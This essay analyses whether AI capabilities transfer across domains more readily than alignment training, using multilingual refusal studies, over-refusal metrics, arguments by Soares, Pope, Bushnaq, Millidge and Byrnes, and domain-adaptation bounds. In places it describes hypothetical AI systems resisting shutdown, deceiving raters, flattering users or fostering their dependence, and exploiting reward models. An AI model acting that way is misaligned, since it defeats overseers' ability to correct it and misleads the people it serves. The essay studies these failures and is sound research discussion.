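# Why capabilities may transfer across domains more readily than alignment training does

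## What the claim says and how transfer is measured

Many researchers in AI safety hold that capabilities generalize further than alignment. They mean that when an AI system faces situations unlike its training, its skills mostly keep working, while the good conduct its developers trained into it is more likely to fail. One way to test this is to compare a model's behavior across human languages. Large language models can answer school and university exam questions in languages with very little text on the web, but a model that does this well may still grant harmful requests in such a language that it would refuse in English.

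Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, gave three models harmful requests in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of the requests in languages with plentiful web text and 43.9% in languages with little, such as Yoruba, Swahili and Khmer. According to *Multilingual support*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score on a translated exam is 98.5% of its English score. The refusal figures come from small open models released in 2024 and the exam score from one of the strongest models of late 2026, so together they only make the claim plausible. Testing it properly requires a precise version of the claim and both measurements from the same model, on comparable scales.

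### How a model acquires skills and refusals

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, developers feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to make it better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Most of the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or Yoruba grammar comes from this stage. Some languages make up far more of the text than others. Developers rarely publish the exact mixture, so Aziz and colleagues sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They call a language high-resource if its share is more than 1% and low-resource if it is less than 0.1%.

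Fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. A common further step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and then adjusts the language model so that its responses earn a higher predicted score. A penalty usually keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. In symbols, the developer looks for the model π that maximizes

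average of r(x, y) over prompts x in D and responses y from π, minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward, π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how far the two models' responses differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The part that matters for transfer is D, the collection of prompts that the developer assembled. A Yoruba prompt that is not in D adds nothing to the average. Whatever the model does with that prompt, it does by generalizing from other prompts or from pretraining.

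*Alignment training* here means any training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes post-training and fine-tuning aimed at producing an assistant whose behaviour matches a written constitution. *Safety fine-tuning* is the part that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely, usually from a narrow set of examples. Researchers measure refusals (responses in which the model declines to help) more often than any other result of alignment training because refusals are easy to count. *Capability* means what a model can do when it tries.

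Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those in its training. The new inputs are called out-of-distribution. A *domain* is a distribution of inputs together with the correct response to each, so English chat and Yoruba chat are different domains. A model is trained in a source domain and tested in a target domain. Translation is an unusually clean shift because it changes the wording completely but mostly preserves the correct response. For example, a model should refuse a request for bomb-making instructions in any language.

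Translated tests measure whether a model carries English standards of harm into another language, which is narrower than whether it is safe in that language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have adopted Western values. A test translated from English would miss that harm.

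### Three claims under one slogan

People use the slogan for at least three different claims, and language data bear on them very unequally.

One version of the claim is that trained good conduct holds in fewer domains than skill does. Researchers can test this directly by comparing refusal rates and exam scores across many languages. It can hold for some kinds of alignment training but not others. Yong and colleagues note that training against toxic or biased output can transfer well across languages, while refusal training does not.

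Even a clear gap between how far capabilities and safety training transfer does not establish its cause, because the two differ in how much direct training they received in each language. Pretraining text contains some Yoruba, so a good Yoruba exam score reflects some direct practice as well as transfer from English. Safety fine-tuning may contain no Yoruba at all. Yong and colleagues examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a system report. Twenty had wide multilingual support, but only 5 reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. This is a difference in *coverage*, the range of domains in which a behaviour received direct training signal. A gap caused only by coverage would close once developers added the missing languages. If the gap persisted at equal coverage, that would be evidence of a cause in alignment itself.

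The slogan can also be a claim about wrong goals. Training examples are usually consistent with more than one goal. If a developer trains a warehouse robot only in buildings where the parcels due for shipping are always the ones on red shelves, "fetch what is due" and "fetch what is on red shelves" earn the same reward. In a building with different shelves, the robot may carry off the wrong parcels just as skillfully. Training left less ambiguity about skill, since a robot that misjudges distances drops parcels in any building.

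A model's failure to refuse a harmful request in Yoruba partly fits this pattern. English-only training is consistent with both "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English", and a model that gives a fluent harmful answer in Yoruba is competently helpful when it should have refused. But the failure does not reveal a goal. The model may not have recognized the request as harmful, or it may have recognized the harm and failed to act on it. Aziz and colleagues point out that these two failures look identical from outside.

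The boldest version of the claim concerns a sudden jump in capability. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, expects alignment to fail when an AI system's abilities suddenly become general enough to master fields far outside its training. How well refusals transfer between languages is weak evidence for or against this prediction, even if the transfer is perfect or very poor. Switching a prompt from English to Yoruba doesn't change the model's weights, and if anything it makes the model less capable.

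### Measuring how much skill survives

To measure how much of a behaviour transfers, researchers need a score in the source domain, a score in the target domain and a rule for comparing them. The simplest rule divides the target score by the source score. Anthropic's 98.5% for Yoruba is such a ratio, and the same table lists 87.0% for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. Both ratios use scores from Global-MMLU, which extends a well-known English exam in school, university and professional subjects to 42 languages.

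Simple division flatters a model on a multiple-choice test. Pure guessing on four options earns 25%, the baseline that *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) states for its own multilingual quiz, and a model that had lost all understanding of a language would still keep a sizeable share of its English score. The usual remedy rescales accuracy so that guessing earns 0 and a perfect paper earns 1:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

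*MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand the audiovisual arts, uses this formula because its questions have different numbers of options. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) applies it to models trained on Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

The figures in this table are invented to show how the choice of measure affects the results. They describe one imaginary model tested in English and in a low-resource language.

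| Measure | English | Low-resource language | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, four-option test | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Accuracy above chance (25%) | 55 points | 39 points | 71% |
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 10% | – |
| Gap between the two refusal rates | 85 points | 35 points | 41% |

The imaginary model keeps 80% of its raw accuracy but only 71% of its accuracy above chance. How much the correction matters depends on the starting score and the size of the drop. If Haiku 5.5 scored 90% in English, an illustrative figure, correcting for guessing would lower its 87.0% to 82%. The correction makes little difference for a model near the top of the scale that loses only a point or two.

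### Measuring how much safety survives

Measuring safety requires both the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it refuses, called *over-refusal*. A model that refused every message would have a perfect record on harmful requests but would be useless. A model that refused half of all messages at random would refuse 50% of harmful requests, slightly more than the imaginary model does in its weaker language, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore subtract over-refusal from the share of harmful requests refused and call the difference *refusal selectivity*.

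The subtraction is equivalent to the correction for guessing. Refusal can be treated as a two-way classification, scored by averaging the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. In English the imaginary model gets 90% and 95%, an average of 92.5%. Random refusal averages 50%, however often the model refuses. With 50% as the chance level, the formula above converts 92.5% to 0.85, which matches the 85-point gap in the table. The 71% for skill and the 41% for safety are therefore both shares of performance above chance, so comparing them is fairer than comparing 80% and 50%.

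Looking at both rates can also change the diagnosis. Suppose harmful refusal fell from 90% to 45% while over-refusal fell from 50% to 5%. Selectivity would stay at 40 points. The model would be more permissive overall but would distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before. The real models that Aziz and colleagues tested did worse. They still refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so selectivity there was about 34 points.

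The same subtraction works for behavior other than refusal. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave models a tool for fetching web pages and measured how often they used it for harmless and for harmful requests. In four commercial models, the harmless rate stayed near 95% in both English and Igbo, while the harmful rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The gap therefore shrank from 56.5 to 22.0 points. The comparison is clean because the models could still use the tool for harmless requests in Igbo.

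### Where the scores mislead

Some researchers count refusals and others count harmful answers. In a language the model handles poorly, the two methods err in opposite directions. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports a harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model, the rate was 4.9% in English and 61.5% in Yoruba. If such a rate includes muddled answers that would help nobody, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

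Anthropic instead reports a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the response did not assist the harm, so a muddled answer counts as safe. To check how much this matters, Nawal and colleagues audited non-harmful answers from four small models told to reply in Chinese or Hindi. Only 40.0% were genuine refusals. In 51.5% of cases, the model said it had difficulty with the language or produced something unusable. A model can therefore look safe in a language because it handles that language badly, which would make safety appear to transfer better than it does. This protection would also disappear as the model improved.

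Both counts miss some important failures. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that existing multilingual benchmarks treat safety as a choice between refusing and complying, and so miss cases where a model goes along with a user's dangerous premise.

Most studies use another language model to grade the responses, and that model may also be weaker outside English. Nawal and colleagues compared their grader with native speakers on a five-point scale of harm and found exact agreement of 85% in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. A gap of a few points between two languages could come from the grader alone, but the fall from 87.9% to 43.9% is much too large for that.

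Averages across languages can also hide poor results in individual languages. Yong and colleagues re-examined published scores for several 2023 chatbots and found that Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.3 for harmlessness across the languages tested but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

Comparing the share of each score retained can mislead when both scores start high. In another invented model, the skill score, already adjusted for chance, falls from 80 to 72, while selectivity falls from 98 to 92. The model keeps 90% of its skill and 94% of its safety, so safety seems to transfer better. Safety looks worse when measured by the shortfall from a perfect score, because the skill shortfall grows by 40%, from 20 to 28, while the safety shortfall quadruples, from 2 to 8. For refusals, the shortfall is often closer to what people care about, since the failures do the damage. The result for the first invented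 model is more trustworthy because safety comes out worse by both methods.

Published results for the strongest models often lack one of the numbers needed to compare capability and alignment transfer. Anthropic tested the knowledge of Claude Fable 5.1 in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, but ran its main single-message tests of harmful and harmless requests in seven: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. None of the seven is a low-resource language by the web-share thresholds of Aziz and colleagues. In these tests, without a system prompt, the model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones.

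## Arguments for and against the claim from how training works

Much of the case for the claim comes from reasoning about training rather than from paired test scores. People who accept the claim do so for quite different reasons, which lead them to expect different behavior from a model in a new language. In 2022, Ramana Kumar, an AI safety researcher, collected nine arguments for the claim and seven against it. Many of them overlap, and most of the dispute is about a few ideas concerning what training rewards and how far its effects extend.

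### The analogy with human evolution

Soares argued in 2022 from the one process that has already produced general intelligence:

1. Natural selection shaped human ancestors by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives.
2. It did not give them a wish for fitness. It gave them hunger, sexual desire and other drives that raised fitness in the environment of the time.
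3. When human intelligence became general, people became skilled at things that selection had never rewarded, such as rocket engineering. Their drives did not turn into a wish for fitness, and they invented condoms.
4. AI training also selects for whatever scores well in a particular set of environments.
5. So once an AI system becomes generally intelligent, its skills should carry over to new fields and its good conduct should not.

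Soares compares general skill to a well that many different training paths slide into. Accurate beliefs and workable plans follow the same principles whatever the task, he argues, so many kinds of training teach them. Those principles leave open what the system is trying to achieve, which he calls a free parameter, and he sees nothing that pulls it toward the developers' intentions with similar force. Growing skill can even undo earlier training. A system that plans well has a reason to avoid shutdown under almost any goal, and this reason competes with any training to accept shutdown.

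Soares uses a hypothetical company to show how misleading early success could be. The company trains an AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play, and also trains it to answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment is easy, but the shutdown training stops working when the system's abilities broaden. Soares therefore treats good answers to moral questions as almost no evidence either way. He admits that this is inconvenient, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared and has not persuaded the skeptics. A theoretical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI systems that pass certain levels of ability without such a failure, though he cannot specify those levels in advance.

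The AI researcher Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that human history is not an example of a trained system failing in a new environment. Evolution produced a learning process, and each person uses it to learn from their own experience. In machine learning terms, an ancient hunter and a modern office worker come from two training runs on different data, so comparing them shows little about how one trained system handles new inputs.

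Pope also explains the sudden leap in human ability without appealing to a general law of intelligence. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments over a 20-year generation, while genetic evolution takes a single step. Other animals lose nearly everything they learned when they die. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and if even one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. AI developers have no comparable gain available, because they already use most of their computing power to train the model itself.

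He does think AI progress could speed up sharply in other ways, for instance if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data. He expects alignment methods to mostly keep working after such jumps, since developers have kept using reinforcement learning from human feedback through many changes in how they build and train models. He worries more about AI systems refining their own data, because models get their values largely from data.

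Pope's objection seems right about the evidence from evolution, but it does not refute Soares's explanation, because skill could have a common structure that goals lack even if human history were no guide. Kumar's list includes some weak experimental support from small demonstrations, such as agents in the video game CoinRun that stay skillful while pursuing the wrong goal. The more developed version of the argument is based on what training rewards, not on evolution.

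### Skill as a broad target

In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, published on August 19, 2026, Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Goodfire AI, argues that developers never fully know what their training environment rewards, because it contains wrong labels, software bugs and strategies that nobody foresaw. General skill lowers the *loss*, the error score that training tries to reduce, in almost any environment, including one they have misunderstood. The intended values lower the loss only if the environment rewards precisely those values. Ordinary mistakes in training should therefore damage alignment more than skill.

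In one of the post's examples, a developer means to train a model on weather records but accidentally loads Spanish Wikipedia. The model will be worse at reciting weather data than the developer hoped, but it will still know more than before. Even a model that cheats its grader may become more skillful, because cheating a good grader is hard.

Mistakes in training for values lack this advantage. If human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, the model learns agreeableness. Bushnaq also considers a model with something like human empathy that must work through millions of mathematics problems. It might use some of its reasoning to consider whether this is a good use of its time. A model with a stranger, more single-minded goal would score slightly better, so training would favor it.

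This argument partly concerns the source domain, where the model was trained. A model that really held its developers' values would sometimes tell graders things they did not want to hear, so training could select against it from the start. If so, a good score in English may overstate how well alignment training worked, even before anyone tests the model in a second language.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a colleague of Soares, had made a related point in 2022, which Steven Byrnes quotes at length in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Yudkowsky argued that reality "hits back" when a model has a false belief, because its predictions fail and training corrects the error, but that there is no such correction when a model's goal fits the training cases and differs from the intended goal elsewhere.

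A direct reply in Kumar's list is that developers train models on preference data as well as on facts about the world, and that preference data correct bad conduct just as prediction errors correct false beliefs. The two kinds of correction seem equally powerful. Developers already put great effort into producing examples of safe behavior, and AI systems can help them produce more, until there are enough varied examples to constrain even very capable models.

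One commenter on Kumar's post objected that the loss function is what corrects the model, and that it does not capture what developers want. For example, a model that deceives its raters gets high ratings. Another added that developers have to notice a bad training signal before they can repair it, and that people often miss such problems even in hindsight. A third rejected the assumption that a reward must be safe to maximize. This commenter argued that a model does not necessarily pursue reward, and that rewards instead change its habits of thought, so a flawed reward may still build good ones.

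Which side is right probably depends on the behavior. A rater can easily see whether a model refused to explain how to build a bomb, so preference data about plain refusals should be fairly accurate. Telling sincerity from skillful flattery is much harder, so the broad-target argument is more convincing for honesty than for the refusals that most multilingual tests measure.

Another objection is that imprecise values may not lead to bad conduct. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay that responds to a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, grants for the sake of argument that today's models behave well because of a messy mix of strange drives. Those drives already produce a fair amount of safe behavior outside training, and similar mixes in stronger systems might do as well or better. The essay compares such systems to image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human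 would make but may still be reliable enough to use. This argument works only if "reliable enough" is an acceptable standard, which is easier to grant for classifying photographs than for an AI system with a lot of power.

### Errors that the world corrects

Bushnaq's other main argument concerns what happens after training, when a model is at work:

1. A model gets evidence when its skills fail. Its code does not run, or its answers contradict one another.
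2. A capable model can use this evidence to find and repair the fault without help from its trainers.
3. Nothing in the world gives it similar evidence that its values differ from the ones its developers intended.
4. So in new situations flaws in skill tend to shrink, while flaws in values tend to stay.

Suppose a quirk in the training data has taught a model that the answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with a 2. The model uses this rule while simulating a suspension bridge in a storm, and the simulated bridge behaves absurdly. The model looks for the error, finds the logarithm, and recalculates it without the rule.

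Suppose developers try to teach a model to value niceness, but the raters also reward flattery, and the model comes to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. The model may notice that it wants people to depend on it, but no failed calculation shows that this desire is a mistake. Whether it gives this up depends on its other desires. It could just as well give up niceness, or merge the two into a new desire.

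People show the same difference. A student whose adrenaline spikes during a math test will try to calm down, because the reaction gets in the way of something the student wants. But few people who use contraception regard their interest in sex as a fault to correct for the sake of reproduction.

One reply is that developers could train a model to want what they intended. It would then have a reason to correct its own values, and it could ask a person whenever it was unsure. Bushnaq accepts that this could work but points out that developers must first instill that wish cleanly enough for it to outweigh the model's other values. Developers would therefore still face the same problem, but for a single trait. This may still be progress, because they can test one trait more easily than everything a model might value.

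Self-correction can also help safety in a way the post does not discuss. A model may fail to recognize a harmful request because its Yoruba is weak. If it translates the request into English and reasons before answering, it may recognize the harm and refuse. The argument applies to a different kind of failure, in which the model understands the request but has no tendency to refuse.

### The unequal reach of pretraining and safety training

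The difference in coverage gives a plainer argument for the slogan, which requires no deep difference between skills and values:

1. A model behaves most reliably in domains where it received direct training signal.
2. Pretraining reaches far more domains than safety fine-tuning does.
3. So skill should hold up in more domains than safety does.

Kumar's list includes an economic version of the argument: data about the world are cheap and abundant, data about what people want from an AI system are expensive, and companies can profit more from improving skill than from improving alignment. Following the same idea, *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends that alignment training cover more types of decisions and more of the contexts where they arise. The new decisions could include whether to evade human control and what to do with an opportunity to run the world. The essay warns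 that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a system that reasons well enough to notice.

A counterargument on Kumar's list is that alignment needs only a pointer to knowledge the model already has. Pretraining has taught the model what harm is, in many languages, so fine-tuning only has to connect this knowledge to the model's behavior, which may take few examples. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost millions of dollars, while fine-tuning it to write summaries cost thousands. If a pointer is enough, the narrow range of safety fine-tuning need not matter much, because the model can rely on what it learned in pretraining in situations that fine-tuning didn't cover.

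Whether a fine-tuned behavior transfers depends on what the fine-tuning connected it to. A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that behavior generalizes relatively well when it depends on concepts and poorly when it depends on simple sensory cues. By analogy, a chatbot's refusals could depend on the idea of harm or on typical English wording, and English-only training could produce either.

The coverage argument also has a weakness, because it leaves open how similar two domains must be for training in one to carry over to the other. For example, refusal training in French might carry over to Spanish but not to Yoruba. Without an independent measure of similarity, a supporter can explain either result by calling the languages close when training transfers and distant when it doesn't.

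### Judging as easier than doing

Millidge (2024) argues the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*. The essay was prompted by a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which conjectured that the reward models that judge responses usually generalize better than the language models that write them. Millidge reasons that recognizing a good outcome is easier than bringing one about, and that alignment depends mostly on the first and capability on the second. If easier tasks generalize better to unfamiliar situations, alignment should generalize further than capability.

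Several kinds of evidence support the premise that judging is easier. Checking a proof generally takes far less computation than finding one. Developers often build a reward model by adding a small component, sometimes a single layer, to a language model, and the result works well without much work. Young children know when they are not getting what they want long before they are good at getting it. People also write about values constantly, so a language model learns a lot about them in pretraining with almost no extra effort.

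Summarizing this position, Byrnes says that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. People can have preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do, and an AI system that learned those preferences could apply them to abilities it gains later.

Millidge adds that uncertainty about whether an outcome is good is easier to handle than uncertainty about how to reach it. A system can assume that an outcome is bad when unsure and will usually do fine, but assuming the worst does not help it work out how to reach an outcome. Developers could give a model this policy, but models do not follow it automatically. In the tests by Aziz and colleagues, the models refused fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages, where they presumably had more reason to be unsure. A model that did follow the policy would also refuse many harmless requests in any language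 it understood poorly.

The larger difficulty is that a model may recognize harm without that understanding governing its behavior. Recognizing harm is itself a capability, and the essay's evidence mostly shows that models understand human values and will continue to in new situations. Soares would agree, and his imaginary company's AI also answers moral questions well. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully know how developers can instill values in an agent of the relevant kind. He also concedes that a policy trained hard against a reward model could find and exploit the reward model's weak points, particularly when the reward model is much smaller than the policy.

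The essay makes a good case that more capable AI systems will understand what people want, but a weaker case that they will act on that understanding.

### How closely people supervise the system

Byrnes thinks the two camps disagree partly because they imagine different amounts of supervision. He describes intellectual progress as a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the ones that make sense and build on those. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody gave them new data. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons by running this cycle for 100,000 years, with much the same brains.

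The cycle also keeps changing the situations that people face. Byrnes imagines a minor god, Ev, who designs the first humans to like sweet food and dislike pain, tests them in prehistoric Africa and leaves. When Ev returns in 2025, people have ice cream, video games and drugs that suppress the appetite Ev gave them. Their drives still work as designed, but people have created options that Ev did not anticipate.

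This story avoids Pope's objection to the usual evolution analogy because Ev corresponds to the programmers and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to AI training. It does not prove that AI systems will turn out badly, and Byrnes notes that Ev might find some of the surprises pleasant. It does suggest that it is hard to predict what an AI system will want after it has spent a long time inventing new options for itself.

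If people stay involved at every step, they can consider each new option as it appears and say what they prefer. The optimists then have a good argument, because the AI system needs only a stable motivation to be helpful or obedient and can ask about the rest. If the system runs the cycle alone for a long time, nobody updates its instructions. It can still learn from the world which ideas are true and which plans work, but it gets no feedback on which of its new options are good.

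Byrnes leans toward pessimism because he expects developers to build autonomous systems. An AI chief executive, for example, would be useless if it could not keep figuring out new things. In early 2025 he thought that publicly available models did not yet run the full cycle to any significant degree. That may be out of date, since AI systems have now proved long-standing mathematical conjectures. But mathematics is a special case because proof-checking software can handle the selection, and no such software exists for law or moral philosophy.

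A reader objected that Ev gave humans only a few crude drives, while developers give language models millions of personal stories, court rulings, philosophy books and written rules of conduct. Byrnes had already acknowledged that programmers might do better than Ev. He replied that the relevant change in AI systems had not happened yet, so the behavior of current models could not settle the question. His logic seems fair, but it leaves his prediction almost as hard to test in advance as Soares's.

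### What the arguments predict for a new language

Suppose researchers test a model in a language that its safety training left out. They give it exam questions and harmful requests, and it replies once to each. The arguments lead to different expectations about those replies, and some don't lead to any.

| Argument | Expected result in a single reply | Where the argument makes a sharper prediction |
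|---|---|---|
| Evolution and the free parameter (Soares) | None in particular | Conduct fails after a large jump in general ability |
| Broad target (Bushnaq) | Skill holds up; refusals depend on how precisely English training rewarded refusing harm | Flawed training data damage refusals more than skill |
| Self-correction (Bushnaq) | Almost none | Skill recovers during long tasks with feedback, and bad conduct does not |
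| Coverage | Skill holds up better than refusals | The gap closes when both receive equal training in the language |
| Pointer to existing knowledge (Kumar's list) | Refusals hold up wherever the model understands harm | A few examples are enough to extend refusals widely |
| Judging is easier (Millidge) | The model recognizes harm at least as well as it answers exam questions | Judgment survives in languages where other skills fail |
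| Supervision (Byrnes) | Little, since a new language is a small change | Conduct drifts during long autonomous work |

The self-correction argument predicts little about single replies because a model gets no feedback on them. It gets none when it misreads a Yoruba exam question, and none when it answers a harmful request. The argument would apply if the model were using tools over many steps. An error message could then reveal that it had misunderstood a Yoruba instruction, but a task's harmfulness would not trigger one.

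The fall in refusals that Aziz and colleagues measured is expected if the coverage argument is right, and it is also compatible with the broad-target argument. It counts against the simple version of the pointer argument, at least for the small models in that study, because those models had learned to refuse in English but often did not refuse in other languages. It does not refute Millidge's claim about judgment. To test that claim, researchers would have to ask the models whether each request was harmful, or look for internal signs that the models recognized the harm, and compare the results with the models' scores on other tasks in the same language.

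Researchers would need a training experiment to distinguish the coverage argument from the broad-target argument. If they add accurate safety examples in the missing language and refusals recover fully, coverage is enough to explain the gap. If they add carelessly translated examples with some wrong labels and the broad-target argument is right, skill in the language should still improve, while refusals may improve little or the model may refuse the wrong requests. That difference doesn't follow from the coverage argument alone.

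Researchers could also equalize coverage by narrowing the capability training. They could teach a model a new skill from a small set of English examples, as narrow as typical safety training, and test the skill in Yoruba. If the skill transferred as poorly as refusals do, the gap would have little to do with alignment itself. If it transferred well, that would be much better evidence for the claim than any comparison between refusals and exam scores.

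## What domain adaptation bounds say about transfer

The coverage argument requires a measure of how similar two languages are, taken before anyone knows whether refusals carried over between them. Domain adaptation, a branch of learning theory, may provide one. It deals with cases where developers have many labeled examples from a source domain but few or none from the target domain, where they will use the model. For example, they might train a spam filter on one person's email and install it for someone else. Similarly, in English safety fine-tuning, developers have English prompts labeled "refuse" or "answer", but their Yoruba prompts are unlabeled.

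In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved an upper bound on error in the target domain. *HySim-LLM* (2025) builds on this work to derive a bound for fine-tuned language models. The original theorem covers yes-or-no decisions, so applying it to a language model means treating the model as a rule that either refuses or answers each request. This ignores muddled answers and partial refusals.

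### The bound and its proof

For every rule that training could produce,

target error ≤ source error + ½ · divergence + joint optimal error

The *source error* is the share of English requests that the model handles wrongly, by answering a harmful one or refusing a harmless one. It is small if safety fine-tuning worked in English.

The *divergence* measures how different the two domains are in terms of the available rules. Any two rules disagree on some fraction of English requests and some fraction of Yoruba requests. Half the divergence is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair of rules, which is therefore between 0 and 1. Calculating the divergence doesn't require knowing the correct response to any request. Developers can approximate it by training a classifier to tell English inputs from Yoruba inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated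 divergence.

The *joint optimal error* is the lowest total error that any single available rule achieves on English and Yoruba. If it is large, no available rule handles both languages well, so developers can't expect to find one by training on English.

The proof compares the trained rule with the rule that has the lowest total error, which I will label h*:

1. In Yoruba, the trained rule can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Its target error is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement in Yoruba.
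2. By the definition of the divergence, their rate of disagreement in Yoruba exceeds their rate in English by at most half the divergence.
3. In English, the two rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Combining these steps gives the bound, because the source and target errors of h* add up to the joint optimal error. The first and third steps use the triangle inequality, which for classification means that two rules can't differ by more than the sum of their differences from a third.

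Estimating the divergence from samples adds a fourth term. With m unlabeled requests from each language, it is

4 · √((2d · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where d measures how flexible the available rules are and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For rules that differ only in a single threshold, d is 1. With 10,000 requests from each language and δ set to 5%, the term is about 0.19. For a large neural network, d is so much greater that this term alone would make the bound useless at realistic sample sizes.

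### A refusal threshold in the wrong place

An invented example shows how the terms behave. A model gives each request a harmfulness score and refuses if the score exceeds 2. In English, scores are normally distributed around a mean of 4 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. In a second language, the means are 2 and −1. All the standard deviations are 1, and half the requests in each language are harmful.

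| | English, threshold 2 | Second language, threshold 2 | Second language, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.7% | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.3% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| Total error | 2.3% | 25.1% | 6.7% |

With the English threshold, the model answers half of the harmful requests in the second language. But its scores still separate harmful requests from harmless ones, since a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one 98% of the time, compared with 99.8% in English. Most of the added error arises because the scores fell while the threshold stayed at 2. Lowering the threshold to 0.5, halfway between the new means, cuts the error from 25.1% to 6.7%. So the misplaced threshold accounts for 18.4 points of the 22.8-point rise in error between the languages, and the poorer separation of the scores accounts for the other 4.4.

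To calculate the bound, suppose the available rules are all the possible thresholds. Two thresholds disagree on exactly the requests whose scores fall between them. Half the divergence is therefore the largest difference between the languages in the probability of any interval of scores. That interval is everything above 3, which contains 42% of English scores and 8% of scores in the second language, a difference of 0.34. The best single threshold for both languages is about 1.1. It has an error of about 7% in English and 10% in the second language, so the joint optimal error is 0.17. The bound is

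0.02 + 0.34 + 0.17 = 0.53

The bound holds, since the actual error is 0.25, but it isn't informative, because refusing at random would give an error of 0.50. Most of the slack comes from the second step of the proof. The thresholds 2 and 1.1 disagree on about 7% of English requests and 17% of requests in the second language, a difference of 0.10. The bound allows for a difference of 0.34 because it has to cover the worst pair of thresholds.

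The example also suggests how skill could appear to transfer better than safety even if the model understands both equally well. On a multiple-choice exam, the model can pick the option with the highest score, so its answer stays the same if the change of language lowers all four scores by the same amount. But if the model refuses only when a score passes a fixed threshold, the same drop can stop it from refusing. Aziz and colleagues point to something similar in real models when they describe failures in low-resource languages as failures of action, not representation.

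*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) found signs of misplaced thresholds in safety classifiers, separate models that flag harmful text. In the study, 600 prompts from English benchmarks were machine-translated into seven Southeast Asian languages, and people corrected the translations. OpenAI's Moderation classifier had an F1 score of 68.1 in English and 36.0 in Tagalog. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on the threshold. A second score, which covers all possible thresholds, fell much less, from 88.0 to 80.1. The classifier also flagged fewer harmless prompts in Tagalog (2.4%) than in English (5.2%), as would happen if its scores had dropped while the threshold stayed fixed.

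In Burmese, the same classifier's F1 score was 0, and its score across all thresholds was 58.3, close to that of a random ordering, so changing the threshold would not have helped much. Even in Tagalog, the change of language may not fully explain the problem with the threshold. Two other classifiers in the study had their best F1 scores at thresholds around 0.1, although developers commonly use 0.5.

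### What a large bound leaves open

A small bound guarantees good transfer, but transfer can also be good when the bound is large. If the means in the second language were 6 and −2 instead, harmful and harmless requests would be easier to separate than in English, and the threshold of 2 would make about 3 errors in 100,000 requests. But the scores would look less like English scores, so half the divergence would rise to 0.68 and the bound would rise to 0.73. Developers therefore can't use the bound to rank languages by how likely refusals are to fail.

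Language models pose a further difficulty because they can easily tell which language they are reading. If the available rules can use a different threshold for each language, the joint optimal error in the original example falls from 0.17 to 0.09, since each language gets its own best threshold. But two rules can now agree on every request in the second language and disagree on every request in English. Half the divergence therefore rises to its maximum of 1, and the bound exceeds 1. Since an error rate can never exceed 1, the bound no longer excludes any possible error rate.

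This makes divergence less useful as an independent measure of similarity. A large language model can tell French from English about as reliably as it can tell Yoruba from English, so both languages would have a divergence from English near the maximum. Researchers could instead measure divergence in the model's internal activations, where French might be closer to English. But making domains look alike inside a model does not guarantee transfer. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) gives a counterexample in which doing so destroys a rule that worked in both domains.

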